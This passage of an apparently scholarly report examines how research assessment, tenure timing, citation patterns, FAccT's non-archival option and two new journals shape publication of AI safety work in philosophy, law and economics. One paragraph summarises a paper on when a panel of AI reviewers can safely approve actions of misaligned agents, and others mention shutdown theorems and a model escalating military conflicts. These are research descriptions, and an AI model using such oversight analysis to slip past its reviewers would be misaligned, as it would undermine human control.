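Small differences in journal scores could produce large differences in funding. The British assessment gave no money for the lowest grade of work and weighted the next three grades 1, 3 and 9. If grades followed the journal list, London's 50% lead over Manchester in average score would become a lead of about 120% in funding. The assessors did not officially use the list, but journal ranks had strongly predicted the results of the 2008 exercise.

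This is good evidence that a ranking can be biased against interdisciplinary work, but not that the innovation researchers changed what they wrote. Rafols and colleagues found no significant trend in diversity over the five years, although that may be too short a period for one to appear.

A bias in research assessment could eventually narrow a field through hiring. Rafols and colleagues cite Harley and Lee's finding that British economics departments had come to favour mainstream economists in recruitment. A department that expects mainstream assessors has a reason to do this, and the effect lasts because the people it turns away might have produced different work for decades. Economics could also have become more uniform without the assessment, so the best test would be to compare Britain with countries that had no such exercise. In *Value for money*, Baccini collects similar claims about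 management research, including an argument that journal lists discourage work of broader social relevance.

Other studies found less bias. A survey of 5,505 people by Boddington and Coe, which Rafols and colleagues describe, found that 51% of researchers thought the 1996 British assessment inhibited interdisciplinary research, while 24% thought it promoted it. But Boddington and Coe found no evidence of systematic discrimination in the results. A Dutch study of 185 university physics programmes also found no bias against interdisciplinary work in an international panel's assessments. Researchers who believe assessors are biased may avoid such work even if the assessors are fair.

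### Slow recognition of new ideas

Departments and funders that look at citations may also undervalue new ideas, because other researchers take time to use them. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied 661,643 articles from 2001 in all fields. They treated an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair counted for more if other papers seldom cited the two journals alongside the same other journals.

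One of their examples is a 2004 paper on a method for imaging brain tissue in thin slices. It cited 19 indexed journals, which make 171 pairs, nine of them new. Its novelty score of 5.79 put it in the top 1% of its field, but it did not reach the top 1% for citations in biology until 2012. By contrast, 89% of articles from 2001 contained no new pairs.

Highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% over fifteen years than comparable articles with no new pairs, but they were less likely to be in that group in the first two years. They also had 15% higher odds of ending up among the least cited tenth. Their odds of being highly cited in other fields were 95% higher, but they had no significant advantage in their own field.

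A tenure committee may vote before this success appears. The imagined philosopher at Saint Louis had her paper accepted only twenty months before the vote. If it were highly novel, its citations would probably still make it look worse than an ordinary paper. Outside letters could correct this impression, but if all the letter-writers come from her own discipline, they belong to the group least likely to cite the work.

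Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel articles appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable articles. The unadjusted average impact factor was higher for novel articles, so this result depends on their adjustments. Journals may also take longer to accept new ideas. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study by Liang and colleagues of about 700,000 publications, which found that novel manuscripts took longer to go from submission to acceptance. That time includes the authors' revisions, and it cannot be measured for manuscripts that were never accepted.

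The novelty measure would miss much of what philosophers consider original. A new argument about shutdown that cites only well-known decision theory would score zero. Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair only if a later paper used it within three years, so the measure leaves out some ideas that nobody followed up. The study's main limitation is that it covers only articles that people wrote, so it shows that novelty can hurt a career but not how many authors avoid it for that reason.

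### Careers between disciplines

The most direct evidence on careers comes from biomedicine. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary each paper was by the share of its references to work outside its main discipline, and grouped people by the papers they wrote around the time of their dissertation. They treated a publishing career as over after five years without a publication.

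Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year eight. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, from the 10th to the 75th percentile, it took more than twenty years for half to stop. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers don't seem to have been worse. A paper that cited nothing outside its discipline was about 18 percentage points more likely than a slightly interdisciplinary one to be among the least cited quarter.

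People who first held a postdoctoral post face tenure review about eight years after the doctorate, so the timing fits the idea that departments reject interdisciplinary candidates. But people also stop publishing when they take a better-paid job in industry. The publication records came from PubMed, a medical database, so a biologist who moved into computer science might look like someone who had stopped publishing. The most specialised quarter of researchers also left sooner than those in the middle, which a simple penalty for crossing disciplines would not explain.

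Among those who stayed, people who started out more interdisciplinary than average became less so, especially in the first few years after graduation, while specialists broadened their work. Berkes and colleagues took care to rule out the possibilities that extreme groups were drifting back toward the average or that the most interdisciplinary people had left. They also cite evidence that researchers diversify after tenure, which fits the idea that they postpone risky topics until their jobs are secure. However, older researchers may simply have wider interests and more collaborators.

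Interdisciplinary work has nevertheless grown since the early 1990s, mostly because researchers who began as specialists broadened their research. A field can therefore become more interdisciplinary even when doing such work early is bad for a career. AI safety might recruit established philosophers and economists in the same way, but they would join later in their careers. Berkes and colleagues also find that former specialists benefit less from interdisciplinary work than people who began with it.

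### Four possible effects on safety research

None of these studies looked at AI safety. The same pressures could affect it in at least four ways, and the cases described earlier give some evidence about each.

Authors may choose questions that will outlast a particular AI model, though this would be a response to slow review more than to publication counting. Thornley chose a philosophy journal for theorems and a machine-learning paper for experiments, which fits this account, but the special issue's paper on lie detectors counts against it. Philosophers like general questions anyway, so the best evidence against the effect would be that philosophers at AI companies and nonprofits write about particular models as rarely as other philosophers do.

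An author may also present a safety problem as part of an older debate in the discipline. Salib's decision to postpone the article on AI rights and Growiec's remarks on what economics journals accept are both consistent with this. Both were describing their own careers, so their accounts are good evidence about motives but poor evidence about how common the behaviour is. Gallow's article hardly changed between the forum and the journal, so referees did not force a new framing on it, but Gallow may have written it with a philosophy journal in mind. A fairer comparison would use work never intended for a journal. If that work relied as heavily on the same disciplinary literature, the pressure to publish in journals would be having little effect.

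This kind of framing can also improve a paper. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Uzzi and others which found that papers combining mostly conventional references with a few unusual ones were the most likely to be highly cited. A philosopher who connects shutdown to decision theory gives other philosophers a reason to read about shutdown, and may find a flaw in the argument that safety researchers missed.

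Counting publications would most obviously encourage researchers to split one project into several articles. A philosopher who needs several articles for tenure gains more from two competent papers than from one long one, unless the department thinks the two are too thin. Butler's results are consistent with splitting, but she counted papers and did not measure how much each contained.

There is little evidence that safety researchers split projects into more papers to raise their publication counts. Thornley's journal article corresponds to half of an earlier contest entry, and the proposed solution came out separately. This could equally be a sensible division, since a reader can accept the theorems and reject the solution. In American law, schools ask for few articles and the student editors of law reviews accept very long ones, which encourages scholars to combine work instead. A series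 of short papers that repeat the same premises and would have fit into one would be evidence of splitting. If researchers with no publication target divided their projects just as finely, the target would be a less likely cause.

Most of the evidence here is against the last possibility, that authors leave out practical recommendations because referees consider them unscholarly or outside the discipline. All three law review articles discussed earlier recommend changes to the law or to how companies build AI. Growiec's referee wanted a more practical paper, and the British assessment rewards engagement and impact. The effect is more likely in philosophy, but even there a missing recommendation proves little, because the author may not have had one. It would be stronger evidence if philosophers regularly made recommendations in preprints and removed them before publication. If they rarely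 removed them, the idea would lose most of its support.

### A test using tenure decisions

A researcher could test all four effects on the same people by comparing everything a group of philosophers, lawyers and social scientists wrote about AI safety in the three years before they got tenure with everything they wrote in the three years after. The researcher should date each piece by its first public draft, because an article published a year after tenure may have been written well before tenure.

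Readers who did not know the dates could then record whether each piece depends on a particular AI model and whether it recommends something a developer or government could do. Software could measure how diverse each piece's references are, using the formula from Rafols and colleagues, and how much text the piece shares with the author's other papers.

A comparison group is essential because AI changes so much in six years. Nonprofit safety researchers with similar training would be suitable, since they don't face a tenure review. Suppose recommendations appeared in 30% of the academics' papers before tenure and 50% after, while the share at nonprofits rose from 40% to 45% over the same years. The estimated effect of tenure would be the difference between the two increases, or 15 percentage points.

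The main difficulty is finding enough papers. A simple before-and-after comparison needs about 93 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% at the usual level of significance. That would take 31 people who each wrote three papers before tenure and three after. The study would need more papers than this because papers by one person tend to resemble each other, and the comparison group would roughly double the number again. The AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* had only 22 items, so the study would probably have to combine several disciplines and countries.

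A change after tenure would be fairly strong evidence that the publication requirement had mattered, provided the nonprofit researchers did not change in the same way. No change would be harder to interpret. Newly tenured academics still want grants, promotion and offers from better universities, and after six years of writing for referees they may no longer want to write any other way. The study would also miss anyone who was refused tenure or left before the review, and these may be the people whose work suited the journals least. Following everyone from the year they were hired would at least identify the people who left and show what they had been writing.

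## The FAccT conference and its non-archival papers

A philosopher who wants computer scientists to judge her paper on AI can send it to a computing conference, but if it is accepted, she may be unable to publish it in a journal, because philosophy and law journals seldom take work that has already appeared in full elsewhere. FAccT, a conference run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, lets her avoid this by making the paper non-archival, which means the proceedings contain only an abstract.

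### The rules

In its 2026 call for papers, FAccT offered a non-archival option to support authors from law, policy, the humanities and the social sciences. It said it did so "to avoid precluding the future submission of these papers" to journals or law reviews. FAccT kept the same wording in its 2027 call.

The author chooses between archival and non-archival publication when she registers her title and abstract, about a week before the full paper is due. She cannot change her choice later, so she has to decide before seeing any reviews. In its author guide for that year's meeting, FAccT (2026) sets the same standards and the same 14-page limit for both kinds of paper. The organisers don't tell reviewers which kind they are reading. But non-archival papers may use Bluebook references, the usual citation style of American law reviews, and a reviewer who sees them could easily guess.

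After accepting a non-archival paper, FAccT publishes its title, authors' names and abstract. The conference website can also link to the full paper if the author supplies a URL. Without that link, a tenure committee that looks up the paper can read only the abstract there.

FAccT generally doesn't let authors submit a paper that is already under review at another conference or a journal. But in its author guide, FAccT (2025) made an exception for a conference-length version of a paper under review at a journal, provided the author chose the non-archival option and the journal's rules allowed it. The exception still applies for 2027, and the current guide excludes only those journal papers that have been accepted or published by the submission deadline (FAccT, 2026). Authors also can't use the non-archival option for a paper they plan to publish at another conference.

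This exception determines whether the conference delays the journal article. A law professor can probably use it freely, because American law reviews expect her to submit the article to many places at once. A philosophy journal that demands exclusive submission may object, so a philosopher would have to ask the editor first. If the editor refuses, waiting for FAccT's decision before submitting to the journal adds several months to an already long process.

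### Decisions in 2026 and 2027

FAccT received a record 985 papers for its 2026 meeting. FAccT (2026) reports that the organisers desk-rejected 52 of them for breaking rules such as those on anonymity and length. Three reviewers read each remaining paper, and a senior reviewer, called an area chair, recommended a decision. In the first round, the conference accepted 109 papers, invited revisions to 304 and rejected 520. It later accepted 216 (71%) of the 304 after revision, for a total of 325 acceptances, a third of all submissions.

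The invitation to revise was new in 2026, and the organisers thought it had improved many papers. Some authors who made every change the reviewers had asked for were upset to be rejected anyway. The organisers want future authors to understand that the changes are required but don't guarantee acceptance. Most journals treat a revise and resubmit the same way.

| Stage | 2026 meeting | 2027 meeting |
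|---|---|---|
| Deadline for papers | 13 January 2026 | 3 November 2026 |
| First decision | about 2 March (48 days) | 22 December (49 days) |
| Final decision | 15 April (92 days) | 23 March 2027 (140 days) |

The final decisions for 2026 came a week later than planned, though only three months after the submission deadline. The 2027 timetable is about 50% longer, mostly because it gives authors and reviewers more time for revisions, as the 2026 organisers had recommended. In 2026, 640 reviewers had to write nearly 2,800 reviews, an average of 4.4 each, and some reviews were too thin to help either the author or the area chair. For 2027, every author must sign up to review. A philosopher who submits one paper may therefore have to review several, and her department is unlikely to give her much credit for it.

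FAccT's 2027 schedule suits law professors better than the 2026 one did. In 2026, authors received their first reviews on 20 February, after the spring season for law review submissions had opened. An author who submitted to the 2027 meeting should receive her reviews on 22 December, about six weeks before the season opens, and can use them to improve the longer article before sending it to law reviews.

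FAccT takes submissions only once a year, so a quick decision doesn't help much if it is a rejection. With a one-in-three chance each time, an author would need three attempts on average. If attempts are a year apart and the successful one takes three months, the average wait for an acceptance is 27 months, longer than the earlier estimate of 20.5 months for Philosophical Studies. Few people would keep submitting the same paper for that long. The conference is better understood as one fast chance at certification, which an author can sometimes take while a journal is considering the paper.

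### How many authors use the option

For 2025, FAccT (2025) accepted 218 papers, one of which the authors withdrew. The proceedings contained 206 of the others in full and 11 as abstracts, so 5% were non-archival. The share was similar in 2024, when FAccT listed eight of roughly 175 accepted papers as non-archival.

Most of the lawyers and philosophers at FAccT evidently don't use the non-archival option. Of the papers accepted for 2026, 30 were listed mainly under law and policy and another 30 under normative foundations, which covers most of the philosophy. Together they made up 18% of the programme. If the share was similar in 2025, when there were only 11 non-archival papers, most papers in these two areas must have been archival. Another 40 papers in 2026 were on "power and practice", an area that draws on history, anthropology and sociology. The organisers did not report submissions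 by area, so the figures don't show whether lawyers and philosophers were less likely to have their papers accepted.

Some authors had both archival and non-archival papers in the same year. In 2024, Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University, who works in both philosophy and computer science, published an archival paper with three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and presented a non-archival paper alone. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, and Emily Black, a computer scientist, also had one of each. These authors decided separately for each paper, and their co-authors probably influenced the decisions.

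A calculation shows why co-authors might disagree. Let a journal article be worth 1 to an author, a full paper in the proceedings *a*, and a talk with a published abstract *n*. Let *q* be the chance that a journal eventually accepts the paper. The archival option is worth *a* and the non-archival option *n* + *q*, so the non-archival option is better when *q* is greater than *a* − *n*. Suppose a philosophy department values a proceedings paper at 0.25 and a talk at 0.1. A philosopher there should choose the non-archival option if she has more than a 15% chance of getting the paper into a journal. For a computer scientist whose department values a proceedings paper as highly as a journal article and a talk at 0.1, the threshold is 90%. If they write a paper together and its chance is between 15% and 90%, one of them has to accept the option that is worse for their own career.

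These values are invented and don't include the time a journal takes. They also depend on the country. South Africa's government, for example, pays universities for a full conference paper but presumably not for an abstract.

### Two papers that went on to journals

Black, Koepke and colleagues, who faced this choice, wrote one of the eight non-archival papers from 2024, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The paper starts from a finding in computer science called model multiplicity. For almost any prediction problem, developers can build several models that perform equally well overall but treat particular people and groups differently. Suppose a bank could build two models that predict loan defaults with the same accuracy. Both approve 60% of white applicants, but one approves 40% of Black applicants and the other 50%. The bank could use the second model without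 losing accuracy, but it would have to look for it first.

Black and her co-authors therefore want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. In American discrimination law, a company whose practice has a much worse effect on one group may have to justify that practice. Under their proposal, the company would have to prove, as part of that justification, that it had made such a search before using the model it chose. They also want new rules on algorithms to include a duty to search. This work is AI safety research under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, but not under the narrower one that many researchers use.

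*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) appeared both at the conference and in the Georgetown Law Journal. Its authors included Black, the law professor Pauline Kim, and researchers at Microsoft and at Upturn, a nonprofit. A draft was on SSRN by 2 October 2023, and Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, featured the paper while it was still forthcoming in the journal. The conference version came out in June 2024 and the journal version that October, a year after the SSRN draft.

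The conference thus brought the paper to a new audience four months before the law review printed it, though the draft was already public. A more important gain was review by people who knew the subject. Student editors check citations well but may not know whether model multiplicity is as common as the authors say, while some of FAccT's reviewers do. Salib and Goldstein had to find such readers themselves for their article on AI rights. FAccT picks the reviewers, so an author can't choose only friendly ones. She can still ignore their comments in the journal version, because the law review decides separately whether to publish it.

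The student editors and the FAccT reviewers were good at checking different things, so their reviews probably overlapped little. Black and colleagues had more work to duplicate, because they needed a 14-page paper for the conference and a full-length article for the law review. They open the conference abstract with what computer scientists have established about multiple models, but in the journal abstract they first describe the common assumption that reducing discrimination always lowers accuracy, and then explain why it is wrong.

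Another paper on the 2024 list probably had more of its review repeated. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how websites where people share AI models, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, deal with harmful ones. They posted a preprint on 21 November 2023, revised it in February 2024, presented the paper at FAccT that summer and posted a third version on 11 September. The article appeared in that year's second issue of *Law, Innovation and Technology*, a refereed journal. Academics reviewed the argument twice, and if the journal used two referees, five people wrote reports on it, not counting the area chair.

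This duplication adds little to the conference's reviewing work. The 11 non-archival papers of 2025 would have needed about 33 reviews, out of roughly 2,300 for all the papers that were not desk-rejected. A journal editor who could see the conference's reports might need only one new referee, but FAccT has no arrangement for sharing its reports with journals.

In both cases the authors still needed to publish in a journal. A philosopher at Saint Louis University could list a non-archival FAccT paper in her third-year review as a sign that experts think well of her work, which might help if she had no accepted articles yet, but her department would expect an accepted article by the tenure vote.

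### Research on future risks

In its calls for 2026 and 2027, FAccT excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing. This could rule out much of the research described in earlier sections. Thornley's shutdown theorems apply to any agent that meets certain conditions and hardly mention society. Jones's model of growth and extinction uses risk figures that he made up. Weil's article is harder to classify, because the catastrophes it covers have not happened but the courts and the rules on damages already exist.

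AI safety is within FAccT's scope. Its listed topics include value alignment, adversarial testing of AI systems, studies that look ahead to future technologies, and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which consider an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. In 2024 it accepted papers on how to make AI agents visible to those who oversee them, why auditors need more than query access to a model, and the risk that language models would escalate military conflicts. The last paper concerns a possible catastrophe, but its authors could test existing models for the behaviour that might cause it.

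All three were archival. Judging by their titles, none of the eight non-archival papers that year was about catastrophic risk, so there is little evidence of how FAccT would treat a philosopher's or lawyer's paper on the subject. The organisers have not reported how many papers they reject as out of scope. Even if they apply the rule generously, an author who reads it may decide not to submit. A paper on AI rights could probably avoid rejection under the rule by focusing on contracts that companies already let AI agents make, but it would be a different paper from the one Salib and Goldstein wrote.

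### Other conferences

The ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) also accepts non-archival papers. EAAMO's *Accepted Papers* page for its fifth meeting marks at least three papers as non-archival, including "The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation" and one about aligning AI systems with people whose preferences differ. An author whose safety work is too theoretical for FAccT may therefore have a better chance at a conference with more economists.

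The ACM's conference on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies how people work together through computers, avoids the second review. From 2027, an author must have a paper accepted by one of two ACM journals before giving a talk at CSCW. There are no annual deadlines, and an author whose paper is accepted after the organisers have set the programme can speak the following year. One set of reviews leads to both a journal article and a talk. This would suit a social scientist whose university counts any indexed journal. It would do less for a philosopher or a law professor, because both journals specialise in how people interact with computers and may be unknown to their colleagues.

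## Two new journals: the Alignment Journal and Philosophy of AI

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether their field needs journals. The founders of the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly than a journal. In 2021 a researcher proposed a Journal of AI Alignment there, and readers raised most of the objections that a new journal still faces.

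### Papers or forum posts

The proposed journal would have published its reviews and named its reviewers. Authors would have had to explain how their work helped align AI systems and separately describe any danger in publishing it. The researcher wanted a journal because some important safety work was hard to get accepted at machine-learning conferences. Forum posts rarely got the close criticism that researchers gave each other in private documents that nobody else could read.

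Most of the replies were sceptical. One critic expected the new journal to have no more prestige than Futures or an existing journal on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and another had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they appeared in the AGI journal. (Futures later desk-rejected Growiec's paper on extinction, so even a journal that safety researchers thought little of could be hard to get into.) The first critic thought papers at the leading AI conferences would do more for the field, though that might change in one and a half to three years. Others worried that a separate journal would cut safety researchers off from the rest of AI research, or that its articles would be a year out of date when they appeared. A commenter with several physics publications could recall only one useful remark about a typo from referees.

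One objection was that a narrow journal would not help anyone's career. The proposer answered that computer scientists get jobs with conference papers and could publish in both conferences and the journal. This satisfied at least one critic, but it doesn't apply to philosophers or law professors, whose departments may give little credit for conference papers.

People who favour papers also argue that writing one forces an author to define terms, state assumptions and address earlier work. The AI safety issue of Philosophical Studies only partly supports this, since Gallow's article hardly changed between the forum and the journal. Gallow may have been careful because the article was meant for a journal, but anyone can write a preprint to the same standard and release it a year sooner.

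Journals are probably better for reaching outsiders, who can't easily tell a good preprint from a bad one. The fellows who wrote for Philosophical Studies got the benefits of both preprints and journals by posting their drafts first, but this meant extra work for them, the editors and the referees.

### The Alignment Journal opens

The Alignment Journal has two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, and eight senior editors who make its scholarly decisions. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The journal first invited selected authors to submit. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it had opened to everyone that month, as planned.

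Authors must post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers or one of two other archives before they submit. Reviewers therefore know who wrote the paper, whereas many philosophy journals try to keep this from them. The journal is archival, so an author can't publish the same work in another journal. It will consider a paper that has appeared at a conference if the author has extended it substantially, but adding background or proofs left out of the first version isn't enough.

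The Alignment Journal will publish each article with a summary by one of its reviewers. It tested these summaries on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. One was by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote the paper on lie detectors in Philosophical Studies. He summarised an article by Abram Demski on an unusual decision theory in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything. Demski proved that in certain problems such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Herrmann explained why this mattered and warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions. He added that readers who wanted surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic.

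A page like Herrmann's would be useful in a tenure file, because a chemist on a university-wide committee could follow most of it. Such a page could also hurt a candidate. Another ODYSSEY reviewer called a paper's main result a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known work, and a committee might remember only that the result was fairly straightforward. Authors who can't agree on the wording with the reviewer and editors may withdraw the article. The organisers had expected conflict over the summaries at ODYSSEY but met very little.

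Rejection is also more public than philosophers are used to. The journal lists each paper on its website once it passes the first editorial check, so that researchers can volunteer to review it. If a listed paper never appears in the journal, readers can guess that the journal rejected it or the author withdrew it.

### What reviewers earn

The journal's draft payment scheme would pay reviewers $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and double that for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn 100 + 20 × 20 + 100, or $600. The table applies the same formula to an eight-page conference paper and to a 90-page article like Salib and Goldstein's on AI rights.

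| Review | 8 pages | 20 pages | 90 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the deadline | $260 | $500 | $1,900 |
| Standard, one week early | $360 | $600 | $2,000 |
| Standard, three weeks early | $560 | $800 | $2,200 |
| Excellent, on the deadline | $520 | $1,000 | $3,800 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with summary | $1,020 | $1,500 | $4,300 |

For papers shorter than ten pages, a reviewer earns more from a standard review after one week than from an excellent one after four. For longer papers, the excellent review pays better, but the editor may not rate it excellent. With a 20-page paper, the three extra weeks are worth it only if the chance of an excellent rating is above 60%. The founders may limit the number of pages that count, and they accept that the scheme would give editors a reason to prefer short papers.

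They think spending about $3,000 a paper on reviewers is reasonable given their estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. If the journal spent that on every paper it reviewed and accepted a third of them, reviewing would cost $9,000 per published article, more than the $1,000 to $5,000 that open-access journals typically charge authors.

The ODYSSEY trial was cheaper, at about $850 a paper. Reviewers were to get $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary. Each paper had an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the summary. If every review was at least useful, the $300 average means that about half were rated excellent, which could reflect good reviewing or generous grading.

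The trial is weak evidence that money makes reviewers faster. It had no speed bonus, and the conference deadlines would have hurried reviewers anyway. They sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference, when the deadlines had passed. Biology Open, a journal in a field where review is usually unpaid, pays a flat £220 per manuscript and requires a good review within a set time, according to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*. Wilson's (2026) interview with the journal's editor, Daniel Gorelick, in *ECR Asks* mentions a preprint Gorelick has released on the pilot. A flat fee is simpler and avoids arguments over which reviews were excellent.

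Most government researchers can't accept payment, and neither can many foreign students on education visas, including many doctoral students in philosophy. They can ask the journal to donate the money to an American charity instead, but the founders admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

AI may soon make the scheme look expensive. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid humans that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than AI did about 119 articles at one medical journal, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

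The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use AI freely and may give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service such as Refine, which charges $30 to $50 a paper. At those prices, the $500 for a standard human review of a 20-page paper would buy at least ten AI reports. A human reviewer can still sign a summary and take responsibility for it, and a tenure committee may care more about that than about the quality of the comments. But if reviewers are mostly checking what an AI system wrote, paying them $20 a page will be hard to justify.

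### How fast it could be

The managing editors eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission. PJIP, a project that surveys philosophy journals, found that external review averaged 94.7 days at 27 journals, and that publication took another 91 days after acceptance at 26. An established AI journal isn't much quicker. JAIR's *Transparent Publishing* (2026) estimates that a paper submitted to the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research on 1 July 2025 and not rejected in the first two weeks had a 20.9% chance of acceptance by 19 November. An author who was invited to resubmit and took six weeks to make the changes would have waited until 19 April 2026, more than nine months after the original submission.

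A four-week deadline starts only when someone agrees to review. After submissions opened, one version of the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review. They needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two of the papers had none. Four papers are too few to show how the journal will work in a year, but finding reviewers could easily take longer than reviewing.

### Theorems first, governance later

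The journal wants work whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. It welcomes experiments if they test such a claim, and it also welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. Slow review at philosophy journals may push authors toward lasting results, as described earlier, but this journal asks for them too, even though it hopes to decide in weeks. Some safety researchers evidently prefer lasting results for their own sake.

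Decision theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics, are among the topics the journal especially welcomes. Thornley's shutdown theorems would have suited it well, and D'Alessandro's article on moral rules might have. For now, it is unlikely to review work on cognitive science or on the governance, ethics and societal impacts of AI. That rules out all three law review articles discussed earlier, and probably Jones's model of growth and extinction. Such articles will still have to go to law reviews and economics journals, where few reviewers know the safety literature.

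Philosophers who submit to the Alignment Journal have to write for an unfamiliar audience, even if their topic is welcome. An accepted article should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, so even an excellent paper could be rejected if it mainly advances a debate among philosophers. The journal doesn't require strict novelty, though. A philosopher might do well there by explaining an old result in decision theory to people who design AI agents, even though reviewers at a leading philosophy journal would probably find nothing new in the paper.

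Three of the four papers under review are mathematical, and the fourth surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, which is typical of the mathematical papers, examines when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions, even if no reviewer has the right goals. Suppose a person values speed and safety equally, but one AI reviewer cares only about speed and another only about safety. If the panel approves an action only when both reviewers prefer it to doing nothing, the action can't leave the person worse off. If the panel can approve an action despite one objection, the speed reviewer alone can get a dangerous action approved. With two reviewers of each kind, the panel can safely ignore one objection, because at least one speed reviewer and one safety reviewer must still have approved.

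The paper's general rule is that a panel can ignore *k* objections exactly when it would still cover the person's values after losing any *k* reviewers. A philosopher could have asked this question, and an expert in voting theory could review the answer. Few philosophers could have written the rest of the paper, which extends the result to long sequences of decisions and tests it on existing models.

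Seth Lazar is the only philosopher among the eight senior editors. Andrew Saxe is a professor of theoretical neuroscience and machine learning, and one of Benjamin Van Roy's posts is in management science. The others work mainly on mathematics, machine learning or AI alignment, and the board has no lawyer or political scientist. The seven advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, and Vince Conitzer, a computer scientist who co-wrote a book on moral AI. Their names will impress a mathematics department more than a philosophy department. The founders say that the journal's topics reflect the board's expertise and will change as the board grows, so a few appointments in law or political science could open the journal to governance research.

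### Philosophy of AI

Philosophy of AI is a journal for philosophers that charges neither authors nor readers. Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller founded it in the winter of 2023–24, together with a society of the same name. The reasons its *About the Journal* gives for this concern philosophy rather than safety. Universities were creating professorships in the philosophy of AI, but journals such as Minds and Machines or AI & Society also published work on other technologies or from other disciplines. The founders also wanted a free-to-read journal in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities. German research funders support it indirectly.

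The first volume of *Philosophy of AI* appeared in 2025. According to Löhr (2025), *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, it contains eleven pieces besides the editorial, seven of which concern the risk of human extinction or what human survival would mean. The main article, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, divides the argument for catastrophe into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each way a premise could fail is a "survival story".

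The division helps show where people disagree. Suppose one person gives the first premise a 10% chance and the second, given the first, an 80% chance, while another person reverses the figures. Both think the chance of extinction is 8%, but the first person expects AI development to stall or stop, while the second expects people to be able to control very powerful systems. They would probably spend money on different things. Four commentaries follow the article, and the three authors reply to them. The volume ends with a debate about whether language models can refer to things in the world, in which Steffen Koch argues that they inherit reference from the text they learned from.

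Growiec's economics paper on a similar subject was rejected eight times, so a journal willing to open its first volume with work on extinction is a real change for authors. But several contributors had ties to the journal. Cappelen, Mitchell Green and Andrea Sauchelli sit on its advisory board and between them wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven pieces. This is common in a first volume, because few outsiders send their best work to a journal that hasn't published anything yet. Löhr describes the journal as double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, but it is hard to keep a target article anonymous when it appears with replies from known critics that look invited. A tenure committee could reasonably give more weight to articles in later volumes.

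The editors promise to decide as fast as they can without lowering standards, to avoid unjustified desk rejections and to publish each accepted paper as soon as it is ready. They also promise to report how many papers they accept and reject. Those figures would matter for careers because departments such as Arizona State's consider how selective a journal is, and a new journal has no reputation by which they could judge this.

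### Why early authors get less credit

The Alignment Journal plans to give every article a permanent identifier and to get a serial number for the journal, which Philosophy of AI already has. A serial number removes one obstacle, since Italy's education ministry ignored articles from journals without one. But it doesn't put a journal on an official list or in a database such as Scopus, or make a hiring committee recognise the name. A journal usually has to publish several issues before a database will include it, and it needs a few years of citations to get an impact factor.

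Philosophies, a free-to-read journal that published its first issue in 2016, shows how long a new journal can take to be indexed and receive an impact factor. Web of Science added it to an index of newer journals in 2020, and Scopus added it in 2021. It received its first impact factor, 0.9, in 2023. Both databases extended their coverage back to the first issue, but this could come too late for an author seeking tenure. A philosopher who joined Saint Louis University in autumn 2016 and published in that first issue would have had to apply for tenure by September 2021, about when Scopus added the journal and two years before the impact factor.

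A new journal can also take years to publish enough for people to notice. TheoretiCS (2025), a journal of theoretical computer science, received 101 submissions and accepted 16 papers from 2021 to 2023, then accepted 30 in 2024. The Alignment Journal's founders also want a modest standard for acceptance, with prizes for the best papers. This suits readers, who can use the prizes to find the best work, but a committee that judges an article by the journal's rejection rate would undervalue a good paper that didn't win a prize.

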